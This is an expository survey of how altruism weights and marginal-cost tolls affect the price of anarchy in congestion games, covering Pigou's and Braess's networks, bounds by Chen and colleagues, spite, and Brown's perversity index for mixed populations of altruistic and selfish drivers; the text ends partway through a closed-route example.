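# Altruistic agents and the price of anarchy in congestion games

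## Congestion games, the price of anarchy and altruism weights

A congestion game models players who share resources that become slower as more players use them. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route to work, the links that a data packet crosses or the machines that run a computing job, and its cost is the sum of the delays on those resources. Traffic researchers have worked with models of this kind since the 1950s, nearly always assuming that each player cares only about its own delay. In a smaller literature, players also have some concern for the delay they cause others. This concern often reduces total delay, but Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) proved in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy* that in some classes of games more altruism makes the worst stable outcome worse.

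The delay on a resource that carries traffic x is its latency, ℓ(x). Social cost is the sum of all players' delays. An equilibrium is a state in which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice.

### Pigou's two roads

The standard first example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, and this version follows Roughgarden (2002), *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*. One unit of traffic has to get from one town to another, and there are two roads. The wide road takes one hour no matter how many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of the traffic that uses it.

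Selfish drivers all take the narrow road, because it never takes longer than the hour they would spend on the wide one. With everybody on it, the trip takes exactly an hour, so the social cost is 1. If a planner sends a share x of the drivers down the narrow road, the social cost is x² + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then arrive in half an hour and the other half still take an hour, so nobody is worse off than at the equilibrium. But this split is not stable, because drivers on the wide road can save time by switching to the narrow one, and they keep switching until both roads take an hour. The social cost at the equilibrium is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3 times the optimum.

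The switching drivers ignore the delay they add for those already on the narrow road. A road's marginal cost, ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), includes both the newcomer's own delay, ℓ(x), and the extra delay the newcomer causes the others, xℓ′(x). The marginal cost is 2x on the narrow road and 1 on the wide road, so the two are equal at x = 1/2, which is the optimal split. More generally, when xℓ(x) is convex for every road, the optimal traffic pattern is the equilibrium that selfish drivers would reach if each road's delay were its marginal cost.

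### Many small players, or a few large ones

Pigou's example is a nonatomic game, meaning that the players form a continuum and each is too small to affect congestion alone. Traffic in such a game is at a Wardrop equilibrium when every route in use between two points takes equally long and no unused route is quicker. If latencies are continuous and never fall as traffic rises, all equilibria of a nonatomic game have the same social cost.

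An atomic game has finitely many players, each of whom noticeably affects congestion, and its equilibria can differ in total travel time. Suppose Pigou's network has just two drivers, the wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes half an hour per driver on it. If both drivers take the narrow road, each needs an hour, for a total of two hours, and neither gains by switching to the wide road. If they split, the total is an hour and a half, and the driver on the wide road gains nothing by switching because the narrow road would then take an hour. Both outcomes are equilibria, but only the second is optimal.

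The price of anarchy is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost, and the price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. In the two-driver game they are 4/3 and 1. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the price of anarchy in 1999, and Papadimitriou later named it. Theorists usually report the largest value each measure can reach in a class of games, such as all networks with linear latencies ax + b, where a and b are not negative.

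Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that the price of anarchy is 4/3 for nonatomic games with linear latencies, so Pigou's two roads are already the worst case. Roughgarden showed that this is typical. For any class of latencies that includes the constants and meets a mild convexity condition, two parallel roads are enough to come arbitrarily close to the worst ratio. The ratio rises as latencies get steeper. It is about 1.63 for quadratic latencies and 1.90 for cubic ones, and it grows without limit as the degree increases. Suppose the narrow road's latency is a high power of x instead of x. The selfish drivers still all take that road and still need an hour, but a planner who diverts a small fraction of them to the wide road makes the trip almost instantaneous for the rest. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved a bound that holds however steep the latencies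 are: the total travel time of selfish traffic is never more than that of an optimal routing of twice as much traffic.

Atomic games have a higher price of anarchy. *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games*, by Koutsoupias and Christodoulou, shows that it is 5/2 with linear latencies. A three-player game from Chen and colleagues, taken without altruism, reaches this figure exactly. The game has six resources, h₁, h₂, h₃ and g₁, g₂, g₃, and the delay on each equals the number of its users. Player 1 can use either h₁ and g₁, or h₂, h₃ and g₂. The options for players 2 and 3 follow the same pattern, with the indices shifted cyclically. If everyone takes the short option, each player is alone on two resources and the total delay is 6. If everyone takes the long option, each h has two users and each g has one, so each player's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the total is 15. This second state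 is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to the short option would be the third user of an h and the second user of a g, and would have the same delay of 3 + 2 = 5.

The best equilibrium is much closer to the optimum than the worst one. *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria* (Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, 2005) puts the price of stability for the same class of games between 1.577 and 1.6.

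Under selfish routing, improving a network can also slow everyone down, an effect called Braess's paradox after the mathematician Dietrich Braess. Suppose two routes join two towns, each with one stretch of latency x and one of latency 1, in opposite order. Drivers split evenly between the routes, and each trip takes 3/2. Adding a link with no delay between the midpoints of the routes makes it best for every driver to take the first variable stretch, cross the link, and take the second variable stretch. All the traffic is then on both variable stretches, so each trip takes 2, although the optimum is still 3/2.

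### How to read the ratio

A price of anarchy is a bound on the worst game in a class, so it does not predict the delay on any particular network. In the earlier three-player game, each player's delay is 5 whichever option it takes. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that in any atomic game that attains the worst-case ratio, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the optimum. Players therefore have no particular reason to stick to these worst-case equilibria. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, examined the textbook games behind the 5/2 bound and found that, under smooth learning rules, almost no starting point leads to the bad equilibrium. But they also found that in nonatomic games with latencies of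 degree p, learners who react strongly to delays can cycle or behave chaotically, and their average cost can then be 2ᵖ times the optimum, far above the equilibrium ratio.

The ratio also depends on the amount of traffic. In Pigou's network, the equilibrium is optimal with half a unit of traffic or less. The ratio peaks at 4/3 with one unit and then falls back towards 1, because the drivers whom the narrow road can help become a small part of the total. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports the same pattern in a standard model of the Sioux Falls road network, where the ratio is 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, rises at intermediate loads, and declines to 1 in heavy traffic.

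The ratio also changes when a constant is added to all costs. If a road with a fixed delay of b is added before Pigou's junction, everyone has to drive it, so nobody changes route. But the ratio becomes (1 + b)/(3/4 + b), which is 8/7 for b = 1 and about 1.02 for b = 10. A modeller can thus make selfish routing look nearly harmless by including more of the road before the junction. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by giving each traveller a reservation cost, the cost at which that traveller would stay at home, and comparing people's savings relative to it. A constant delay raises the reservation cost and the actual cost equally, so the savings do not change. This method requires a further judgement about whose savings can be compared with whose, and that judgement affects the results. In their study of Zurich's roads, the toll rate that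 looked least efficient was about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ francs per kilometre on one assumption and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ on another.

The ratio is still useful for studying altruism. Comparing the worst case with and without altruists, over the same class of games and with costs counted the same way, shows how altruism can affect the worst case. Predicting its effect on traffic on a particular morning requires more than this comparison.

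### The altruism weight

The model of altruism that most of this literature shares is linear. Write Cᵢ for the delay of player i and C for the social cost. A player with altruism weight α, a number from 0 to 1, acts so as to minimise its perceived cost:

(1 − α) · Cᵢ + α · C

At α = 0 the player is selfish, and at α = 1 it minimises total delay. Since C already contains Cᵢ, the same expression equals Cᵢ plus α times the delay of everyone else, so α is the weight a player gives to a minute of someone else's delay relative to a minute of its own. A driver with α = 1/4 will accept one more minute on the road if this saves other people more than four minutes in total. A driver with α = 1 still counts its own minute as much as a stranger's.

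Chen and colleagues trace the idea to a suggestion that the economist John Ledyard made in the 1990s. They do not claim that it describes people accurately. They chose it to learn whether altruism changes outcomes and in which direction, and for that its simplicity is an advantage. It does leave out several motives that the word "altruism" might bring to mind:

- A linear altruist has no taste for fairness. In Pigou's optimum half the drivers take twice as long as the other half, and someone who dislikes unequal outcomes might object to that; a driver with α = 1 does not.
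- The weight does not depend on how others behave or what sort of people they are. Under reciprocity, players return kindness for kindness and hostility for hostility, and in some economic models people are generous only towards those they believe to be generous too.
- Spite would be a negative α. The formula allows it, but many of the theorems fail there.

Players act on perceived cost, but social cost still measures actual delay. Chen and colleagues justify this on the ground that the system's performance does not depend on how individuals feel about it. When all n players have the same α, summing perceived costs instead would make no difference, because the sum is (1 − α + αn) times the social cost and the factor cancels from the ratio. In a mixed population it would matter, because a minute lost by an altruist would count for less than a minute lost by a selfish driver. Each lost minute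 is counted once in full for the driver who loses it and again with weight α for every other driver who is an altruist, and an altruist has one fewer altruist among the other drivers than a selfish driver has.

Papers write the weight in different ways, and the same number can mean quite different things. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues, in their work of 2010 on atomic games, put weight 1 − θ on the player's own cost and θ on the cost of all the others (their letter is ξ). Dividing by 1 − θ turns this into own cost plus θ/(1 − θ) times the others' cost, so

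α = θ/(1 − θ), for θ up to 1/2.

A weight of θ = 1/3 thus corresponds to α = 1/2, and θ = 1/2 is already full altruism. When θ is above 1/2, players care more about a stranger's delay than about their own, which has no counterpart on the α scale. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) keep the player's full payoff and add a multiple a of the social welfare, which corresponds to α = a/(1 + a). Chen and David Kempe used a version in 2008 that is easy to misread. It puts weight 1 − β on the player's own cost and β/n on the social cost, so with 100 players, β = 1/2 may look like half altruism but corresponds to α = 1/101.

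Nonatomic games need one more step. A single driver in a continuum adds nothing measurable to the social cost, so the formula as it stands would leave every altruist with α below 1 driving like an egoist. Chen and colleagues get round this by starting from finitely many drivers, each of whom carries a small amount of traffic δ. A driver who joins a road and brings its traffic up to x raises the total delay there by

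xℓ(x) − (x − δ)ℓ(x − δ).

Divide by δ, to express this per unit of traffic, and let the drivers become ever smaller and more numerous. The quotient turns into the derivative of xℓ(x), which is the marginal cost ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x). With weight 1 − α on the driver's own latency and α on the marginal cost, the perceived cost of a road is

(1 − α) · ℓ(x) + α · (ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x)) = ℓ(x) + αxℓ′(x),

and the perceived cost of a route is the sum over its roads. Chen and colleagues offer a psychological reading of the derivative. People who say that their own car makes no difference to the traffic are reasoning with the first formula, and people who ask what would happen if everyone drove as they do are reasoning with the second. The term αxℓ′(x) is also exactly what a selfish driver would face under a road charge worth that many minutes, so altruism in a nonatomic game is the twin of a marginal-cost toll,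 collected in full when α = 1.

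## Many small drivers: altruism as an internal toll

Selfish drivers who pay a toll worth αxℓ′(x) minutes on every road rank the routes in the same order as altruists with weight α at any level of traffic, so the two populations have the same equilibria. Any theorem about one population's delay therefore also holds for the other, provided that the social cost excludes toll payments. Papers in this literature leave them out because the money passes from drivers to whoever runs the road and is not lost. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, describes marginal-cost tolls as a way to induce artificial altruism.

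In Pigou's network, a driver with weight α perceives a cost of (1 + α)x on the narrow road and 1 on the wide one. Drivers stop switching when x = 1/(1 + α), and the social cost is then (1 + α + α²)/(1 + α)². This is 1 for selfish drivers, 7/9 for α = 1/2 and 3/4 for α = 1, so a weight of 1/2 achieves eight ninths of the possible saving. Altruism also helps in Braess's network, where selfish drivers all use the new link and the average trip costs 2. With weight α, only a share (1 − α)/(1 + α) of drivers use the link. At α = 1/2 a third of them use it and the average cost is 14/9, and at α = 1 nobody does and the average cost is 3/2.

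A toll changes behaviour only if it differs between the options. Suppose each user picks one facility, and the delay on each facility is a·ln x plus a constant, where a is the same for all facilities but the constant may differ. Then an altruist's internal toll, xℓ′(x), equals a on every facility at any level of use, so selfish users already choose what altruists would. Milchtaich (2002), in *Social Optimality and Cooperation in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proved that logarithmic growth is the only case in which selfish equilibria are optimal whatever the constants are.

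### The quantity that the drivers minimise

Full altruism leads to the optimum on every network, not only on these two. The proof uses a potential function. Imagine that the x drivers on a road arrive one after another, and add up the perceived cost that each meets on arrival. The sum is the integral of ℓ(t) + αtℓ′(t) from 0 to x. Integration by parts turns ∫tℓ′(t)dt into xℓ(x) − ∫ℓ(t)dt, so the road contributes

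(1 − α) · ∫₀ˣ ℓ(t) dt + α · xℓ(x).

Let Φ be the total of this expression over all roads. If a little traffic moves from one route to another, Φ changes by the amount of traffic that moves times the difference in perceived cost between the routes. No driver can therefore gain by switching at a minimum of Φ. The reverse also holds when xℓ(x) is convex on every road and ℓ never falls, because Φ is then convex and every local minimum is global. So the equilibria are exactly the traffic patterns that minimise Φ. Chen and colleagues note that a computer can find them efficiently on road networks, even when drivers have many origins and destinations.

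At α = 1 the integral drops out and Φ is the social cost. Fully altruistic drivers, or selfish drivers who pay the full marginal-cost toll, therefore minimise total delay without anybody directing them. At α = 0 only the integral remains, which selfish traffic minimises. For α between 0 and 1, Φ is a weighted average of the integral and the social cost.

Milchtaich (2021), in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, used this average to answer a question that the price of anarchy leaves open. A falling price of anarchy means that the worst game in a class gets better, but the worst game may be a different one for each α, so some particular road network might still get slower as its drivers become kinder. Write Φ₀ for the selfish potential and C for the social cost, and let f be an equilibrium for a weight r and g an equilibrium for a larger weight s. Since each minimises its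 own average,

(1 − r)Φ₀(f) + rC(f) ≤ (1 − r)Φ₀(g) + rC(g),
(1 − s)Φ₀(g) + sC(g) ≤ (1 − s)Φ₀(f) + sC(f).

Multiplying the upper line by 1 − s and the lower one by 1 − r, then adding them, cancels the Φ₀ terms and leaves (s − r)C(g) ≤ (s − r)C(f). So if all drivers share the same weight, a larger weight never increases total delay on any network.

### The bound of 1/α

The same potential limits the damage when altruism is only partial. Latencies do not fall as traffic rises, so ∫₀ˣ ℓ(t)dt is at most xℓ(x), and Φ is at most the social cost. The integral is also never negative, so Φ is at least α times the social cost. Hence αC ≤ Φ ≤ C for every traffic pattern. Let f be an equilibrium and f* an optimal pattern. Because f minimises Φ,

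C(f) ≤ Φ(f)/α ≤ Φ(f*)/α ≤ C(f*)/α.

The price of anarchy is therefore at most 1/α. The bound is 2 if drivers give a stranger's minute half the weight of their own, and 4 if they give it a quarter. It holds for networks of any shape and latencies of any steepness, whereas the price of anarchy for selfish drivers has no upper limit when latencies can be arbitrarily steep.

Chen and Kempe (2008), in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing*, stated the bound for populations in which every driver's weight is at least α. Chen and colleagues repeat "(at least)" in their introduction, but the theorem they prove is for one common weight. The proof needs this restriction because drivers with different weights perceive different costs on the same road, and in general there is no single Φ for them to minimise.

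For a restricted class of latencies the guarantee is much better than 1/α. Chen and colleagues show that if all latencies are polynomials of degree at most p with non-negative coefficients, and A stands for 1 + αp, the worst ratio is

1 / [A · (1 − p/(p + 1) · (A/(p + 1))^(1/p))].

For p = 1 this simplifies to 4/(3 + 2α − α²), which Chen and Kempe had already found for linear latencies. The formulas give these worst cases:

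| Common weight α | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Any latency with xℓ(x) convex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 1.90 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the improvement comes at low altruism weights. With linear latencies, a weight of a quarter halves the excess over the optimum, and a weight of a half removes four fifths of it. The general bound of 1/α in the last column is very pessimistic for realistic roads. With polynomial latencies, the worst ratio approaches 1/α only slowly as the degree grows. At α = 0.1, where the general bound is 10, polynomials of degree 20 reach only about 2.5.

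### The worst case has two roads

The table holds for every network, and two parallel roads are enough to produce each number in it. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between a road with latency x and a road with fixed latency 1 + α. If all drivers take the variable road, its latency is 1 and its perceived cost is 1 + α, the same as the fixed road's. No driver has a reason to switch, so this is an equilibrium, and its social cost is 1.

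If a planner put a share x of the drivers on the variable road and the rest on the fixed road, the total delay would be x² + (1 − x)(1 + α). This is lowest at x = (1 + α)/2, where it equals (1 + α)(3 − α)/4. Without the planner, everyone stays on the variable road and the total delay is 1, so the ratio of the two delays is 4/(3 + 2α − α²). When α = 0.5, the fixed road takes an hour and a half, and everyone stays on the variable road and needs an hour. The planner would move a quarter of the drivers to the fixed road, and the other three quarters would then need 45 minutes each. The average trip would be 0.5625 + 0.375 = 0.9375 hours, which gives a ratio of 1/0.9375 = 16/15.

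In the example, the detour is just long enough to keep the altruists from taking it. A driver who switched would lose half an hour and save the others an hour in total, so at a weight of one half the loss and the weighted saving are equal. In Pigou's own network, where the wide road takes only an hour, the same drivers come closer to the optimum, with a total travel time 28/27 of the minimum.

To show that no network does worse, Chen and colleagues work road by road. Take a road that carries traffic r at equilibrium, and compare it with any other amount x. They define σ as the largest value, over all latencies in the class and all r and x, of

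rℓ(r) / [xℓ(x) + (r − x)(ℓ(r) + αrℓ′(r))].

This is the ratio in a two-road game of the kind just described, with the fixed road as slow as the drivers will tolerate. By the definition, xℓ(x), the total delay on the road in the other pattern, is at least rℓ(r)/σ plus (x − r) times the road's perceived cost at equilibrium. Now let x be the optimal traffic and sum over all roads. Every driver at equilibrium is already on a route with the lowest perceived cost, so moving traffic to the optimal pattern, with perceived costs held at their equilibrium values, cannot lower the total perceived cost. The (x − r) terms therefore sum to at least zero, and the optimal social cost is at least 1/σ times the equilibrium's.

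The argument uses the equilibrium only to show that the sum of the (x − r) terms is not negative. Drivers who choose their route anew each day also meet this condition on average, as long as none of them could have had a noticeably lower perceived cost over a long period by always taking the same route. Chen and colleagues therefore extend the bound to these drivers, whose average delay over the period is at most σ times the optimum.

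### Different weights on parallel roads

Real drivers are unlikely to all have the same α. Chen and Kempe proved that an equilibrium still exists on every network when α varies between drivers, but their proof doesn't show how to find it. On parallel roads between two points, the price of anarchy is at most 1 divided by the average α, however α is distributed across the population.

This works because the drivers sort themselves. The less altruistic ones end up on roads with shorter delays, and the more altruistic ones on roads that take longer but have a lower marginal cost, meaning that an extra car adds less to total travel time. Chen and colleagues use this sorting to split the traffic by weight and bound each group separately. For convex latencies, the resulting bound is the harmonic mean, over the population, of the worst ratio that each driver's weight would produce if everyone shared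 it. If half the drivers are selfish and half fully altruistic, and latencies are linear, this gives 1/(½ · ¾ + ½ · 1) = 8/7. If all the drivers have α = 0.5, the bound is 16/15, which is better. In general, for a given average weight, the bound is lowest when everyone is equally altruistic and highest when every driver is either fully selfish or fully altruistic.

Chen and colleagues call this a philosophical interpretation and add that the formula is not always tight. The caution is warranted, because in Pigou's own network uniform altruism does worse than a mixed population with the same average weight, despite having the better guarantee. If half the drivers are selfish and half are fully altruistic, the selfish half takes the narrow road and the altruists take the wide one, which gives the optimal social cost of 3/4. If every driver has weight one half, two thirds of them take the narrow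 road and the social cost is 7/9. In networks more complex than a set of parallel roads, the average weight gives no bound on the inefficiency, since a mixed population can do arbitrarily badly even if nearly all of it is altruistic.

### Spite

Chen and Kempe also let the weight α be negative, so that drivers get some satisfaction from the delay they cause. Their bound for linear delays, 4/(3 + 2α − α²), still holds. At α = −0.5 it is 16/7, or about 2.3, compared with 4/3 for selfish drivers.

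The two-road example works here too, with the fixed road now taking 1 + α hours, or half an hour when α = −1/2. Everyone takes the variable road, which then takes an hour, because each driver's pleasure in delaying the others offsets half an hour of their own delay. A planner would send three quarters of them to the fixed road, for an average of 0.4375 hours. As α approaches −1, the bound grows without limit. A driver with α = −1 perceives no delay on the variable road, however full it is, because the pleasure of delaying others by a minute cancels out each minute of their own delay.

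The 1/α argument has no counterpart for spite, because it relies on Φ being at least some positive multiple of the social cost. Milchtaich's comparison of two weights also holds for negative weights, as long as perceived costs still rise with traffic. So making everyone more spiteful, down to a weight of −1, never reduces total delay on a given network with linear latencies.

### One toll, many wallets

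Road authorities charge tolls in money, and drivers value their time differently. Suppose an authority charges v · xℓ′(x) francs on each road, where v is its estimate of the value of a minute. A driver who values a minute at w francs experiences this toll as (v/w) · xℓ′(x) minutes, and so behaves exactly like an altruist with weight v/w, though not out of concern for others. For example, a driver who values a minute at 2v francs behaves like an altruist with weight 1/2, and one whose employer refunds the toll behaves like an egoist.

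Chen and colleagues point out that all their theorems can also be read as results about tolls. If drivers with different incomes face the same toll, the outcome is the same as when drivers differ in altruism. On parallel roads, the price of anarchy is then at most 1 over the average of v/w.

The theorems cover weights from 0 to 1, so an authority that wants to stay within them has to set v no higher than the lowest value of time among the drivers. A driver who values a minute at half the official rate v has a weight of 2, and reacts as though a stranger's minute mattered twice as much as his own. If all drivers in Pigou's network are like this, the toll is twice as high as it should be, only a third of them take the narrow road, and the social cost is 7/9. A toll half as high as it should be, which gives a weight of one half, leads to the same social cost.

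The toll in this equivalence also has to vary with the traffic. Pigou originally proposed a simpler toll, fixed at the harm one more driver would do on each road when traffic is optimal. This too produces the optimum if drivers respond to it in full. If they give it only half the intended weight, the half-hour toll in Pigou's network counts as a quarter of an hour, and three quarters of drivers stay on the narrow road, for a social cost of 0.81. A toll of xℓ′(x) rises with traffic, so at the same half weight only two thirds stay and the cost is 0.78. Altruists correspond to the varying toll, because their concern grows with the number of people they are delaying.

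### What the guarantee rests on

Latencies must be smooth so that the marginal cost exists, and xℓ(x) must be convex. Without convexity, even full altruists can settle on a split that doesn't minimize social cost. Suppose one unit of traffic uses two identical roads on which the delay rises quickly and then levels off, such as ℓ(x) = 1 − (1 − x)⁴. If the traffic splits evenly, the marginal costs are equal and no full altruist has a reason to switch roads. The social cost is about 0.94. Sending 78 per cent of the traffic down one road and 22 per cent down the other would lower it to about 0.92, because extra traffic barely slows a road that is already slow. The even split is unstable, since any small imbalance makes the fuller road look better to altruists and so tends to grow.

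Altruists also need to know how much harm they do. A driver can read the delay on a road from a clock or a map, but the harm, xℓ′(x), depends on how quickly the delay would change with more traffic, which a driver cannot observe. If everyone underestimates the harm by the same factor on every road, the effect is the same as a smaller α. For example, full altruists who see only half the harm they do behave like half altruists, and with linear latencies they stay within a factor of 16/15 of the optimum. Errors that differ from road to road are not equivalent to a change in α, and the theorems do not cover them.

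Altruism at α = 1 guarantees optimal equilibria only if the drivers are also small. Kleer and Schäfer (2017) proved in *Tight Inefficiency Bounds for Perception-Parameterized Affine Congestion Games* that, even with finitely many players, a toll and an equal amount of altruism have the same equilibria. But these equilibria need not be optimal. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that the price of anarchy under the marginal-cost toll is 3 for linear latencies.

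Finally, the weights must be bounded away from zero, and on networks other than parallel roads they must be the same for everyone. Brown notes that marginal-cost tolls are optimal on every network when all users trade time against money at one known rate, but that this guarantee no longer holds when their rates differ. If some drivers ignore the toll, total delay can be considerably higher than with no toll.

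## When only some drivers are altruistic

When some drivers respond to a marginal-cost toll and others ignore it, they behave like a mixture of fully altruistic and selfish drivers. Brown is interested in the case where the same mixture arises because self-driving cars programmed to keep total delay low share the road with ordinary commuters. Suppose that a share r of the drivers is selfish, while the rest have α = 1 and choose routes by marginal cost.

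On Pigou's two roads, the social cost reaches its optimum of 3/4 when half the drivers are altruists. A smaller share a also lowers the cost, to 1 − a + a², because all the altruists take the wide road. If a quarter of the drivers are altruists, the cost is about 0.81. A share above one half leaves the cost at 3/4, because the extra altruists take the narrow road, which still carries half the traffic.

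### Three roads on which altruism does harm

Now suppose three roads connect two towns. Road A always takes two hours, road B takes 2x hours when a share x of the traffic uses it, and road C always takes one hour. Half the drivers can use A or B, and the other half can use B or C.

If everyone is selfish, the first group stays on B, because A takes twice as long, and the second group takes C. B then carries half the traffic and takes an hour. Every trip takes an hour, so the social cost is 1. A planner could not improve on this, since sending first-group drivers to A would add at least as much travel time there as it saved on B.

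Suppose the first group becomes altruistic. An altruist on B compares the two hours on A with the marginal cost of B, which is 4x, or two hours when B is half full. One of these hours is the driver's own and the other is the delay the driver causes others. Moving to A would add one hour to the altruist's trip and save the other drivers one hour in total, so a driver with α = 1 is willing to move. If all the altruists do, B empties, and selfish drivers on C switch to B until it again takes an hour. The altruists now need two hours and the selfish drivers one, so the social cost is 1.5. Nobody has a reason to move, because the marginal cost of B is still two hours and C is no faster than B.

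Each altruist has given up an hour and nobody has gained, since the selfish drivers also needed an hour on C. An altruist calculates marginal cost by assuming that other drivers will keep their routes, but here selfish drivers take up the space as soon as it appears.

Both groups are indifferent at this equilibrium, so 1.5 is only the worst of several possible outcomes. Every equilibrium has half the traffic on B. If a share s of all drivers are altruists on A, the social cost is 1 + s, which ranges from 1 to 1.5. Small changes to the travel times can eliminate the better outcomes. If A takes 1.99 hours and C takes 1.01, the only equilibrium puts all the altruists on A and all the selfish drivers on B. The social cost is then 1.495, compared with 1.01 if everyone is selfish.

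This example is the linear, half-and-half case of a construction in Brown's paper. His version lets the selfish drivers use all three roads, but the result is the same because they never choose A when C takes half as long.

### The perversity index

Brown measures the harm with the perversity index. This is the largest ratio, over a class of games, between the social cost of the worst equilibrium with some altruists present and the social cost if everyone were selfish. An index of 1 means that altruists never increase the social cost, and a higher index is the largest factor by which they can increase it.

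Brown's theorem covers series-parallel networks, which are networks built from single roads by joining pieces end to end or side by side. If the latencies are polynomials of degree at most p with non-negative coefficients, the perversity index is

1 + pr, when the selfish share r is at most 1/2, and
1 + p(1 − r), when r is at least 1/2.

He presented the result again at a control-theory conference in 2021, in *When Altruism Is Worse than Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. For other convex latencies, γ − 1 replaces p, where γ is the largest ratio of marginal cost to latency on any road.

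Three roads are enough to reach the index for every p and r. Road A takes p + 1 hours and road C takes one hour. Road B has latency (x/m)ᵖ, where m is the share of drivers in the larger group, altruistic or selfish, so it takes one hour when it carries m. Each wasted trip on A requires one altruist to make it and one selfish driver to take the altruist's place on B, so there are at most as many wasted trips as drivers in the smaller group. Each wasted trip lasts p hours longer than necessary. The harm is therefore p times the smaller group's share, and it is largest when the groups are equal.

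The next table compares Brown's index with the price of anarchy for selfish drivers. The last column shows the shares of selfish drivers at which the index is higher.

| Degree p | Price of anarchy, all selfish | Perversity index, half selfish | Selfish share at which the index is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 33% to 67% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 | 31% to 69% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.5 | 30% to 70% |
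| 4 | 2.15 | 3 | 29% to 71% |
| 10 | 3.51 | 6 | 25% to 75% |

Altruists can raise total latency by half, even though selfish drivers on roads with linear latencies never raise it more than a third above the optimum. The 4/3 bound applies only when all drivers are selfish, so it does not limit the total latency of a mixed population. In the three-road example the selfish equilibrium is already optimal, so the altruists cause the whole increase. The worst case for selfish drivers is a different network, Pigou's, where altruists reduce total latency.

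The gap widens with steeper latencies, because the index grows in proportion to p while the price of anarchy grows only like p/log p. For any mixture of altruistic and selfish drivers, there is some degree p at which the worst case is worse than if everyone were selfish. This settled a question from research on traffic that a planner partly controls. Earlier work had shown that the price of anarchy has no upper limit if any fixed share of the traffic is selfish and latencies can be arbitrarily steep, but it had left open whether altruists at least improve on the all-selfish guarantee.

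### Why the harm has a limit

Let L be the trip time when everyone is selfish. Brown's proof uses a lemma from Shreyas Sekar and colleagues (2019) that, on a series-parallel network, the selfish drivers' trips take no longer than L after the others become altruistic. Some route always takes at most L, and selfish drivers choose the fastest route.

When altruists are in the minority, the proof bounds their travel times directly. If latencies are polynomials of degree p, a route's marginal cost is at most p + 1 times its latency, so a route that selfish drivers use, with latency L, has a marginal cost of at most (p + 1)L. Altruists choose the route with the lowest marginal cost, and a route's latency never exceeds its marginal cost, so their trips also take at most (p + 1)L. If selfish drivers make up a fraction r of the traffic, total travel time is at most rL for them plus (1 − r)(p + 1)L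 for the altruists, which adds up to (1 + p(1 − r))L.

This bound is loose when most drivers are altruists, so Brown bounds how much each switch of route adds to total delay. Total delay is a convex function of traffic, so the mixed pattern's total delay exceeds the all-selfish pattern's by at most the sum, over all drivers, of the marginal cost of their new route minus that of their old one, both measured in the mixed pattern. Altruists add nothing to this sum because they are already on the routes with the lowest marginal cost. A selfish driver's new route has a marginal cost of at most p + 1 times its latency. The old route's marginal cost is at least that latency, since otherwise the old route would be faster and the driver would not have switched. Each selfish driver therefore adds at most pL, and total delay in the mixed pattern is at most (1 + pr)L.

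Brown states the theorem for any division of the routes between the two groups, which is more than the lemma supports. If selfish drivers can use only one road and altruists move onto it, the selfish drivers' trips get longer. This problem doesn't arise in the worst-case construction, where selfish drivers can use every road.

A planner who controlled the altruists could always avoid the harm by sending them where they would have gone if they were selfish. The other drivers would then have no reason to change their routes. Traffic engineers call this kind of control Stackelberg routing. In the three-road example, the planner would keep the altruists on B. Without a planner, they go to A because each follows the marginal-cost rule, which ignores how the selfish drivers will respond.

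### Conditions that rule out harm

The three-road example works only because the altruists cannot use C. If they could, they would prefer its one hour to the two hours on A, and the social cost would stay at 1. Brown reports that he and Jason Marden proved in 2017 that altruists never increase total delay on parallel roads that are open to all drivers. This is stronger than the bounds of Chen and colleagues for parallel roads, because it applies to every network, not only the worst one. A similar pattern holds for finitely many players who each pick one resource from a common list. With linear latencies and a share a of full altruists, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives a price of anarchy of at most (4 − 2a)/(3 − a), which falls steadily from 4/3 to 1 as a rises from 0 to 1.

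Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, extend the guarantee to all series-parallel networks, provided that altruists and selfish drivers have the same routes and that every route the roads physically form is open. They prove that turning any number of selfish drivers into altruists then leaves total delay unchanged or lowers it. The proof considers the reverse change, in which a few altruists become selfish. Traffic falls on the routes that altruists use and rises on the routes that selfish drivers use. Because altruists use the routes with the lowest marginal cost, the traffic moves to routes where each car adds at least as much delay.

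Hill and Brown show what happens when either condition fails. If the groups have different routes, total delay can rise, as in the three-road example. In their version, two units of traffic share roads with latencies 1 + d, xᵈ and 1, and total delay rises from 2 to 2 + d.

Their example of a closed route is closer to Braess's paradox. Two units of traffic travel between two towns through a midpoint. Each leg has a narrow road with latency x and a wide road that takes one hour, but drivers may not take the wide road on both legs. There is also a bypass that takes three hours. If everyone is selfish, one unit goes narrow then wide, the other goes wide then narrow, and each trip takes two hours, for a total of 4.

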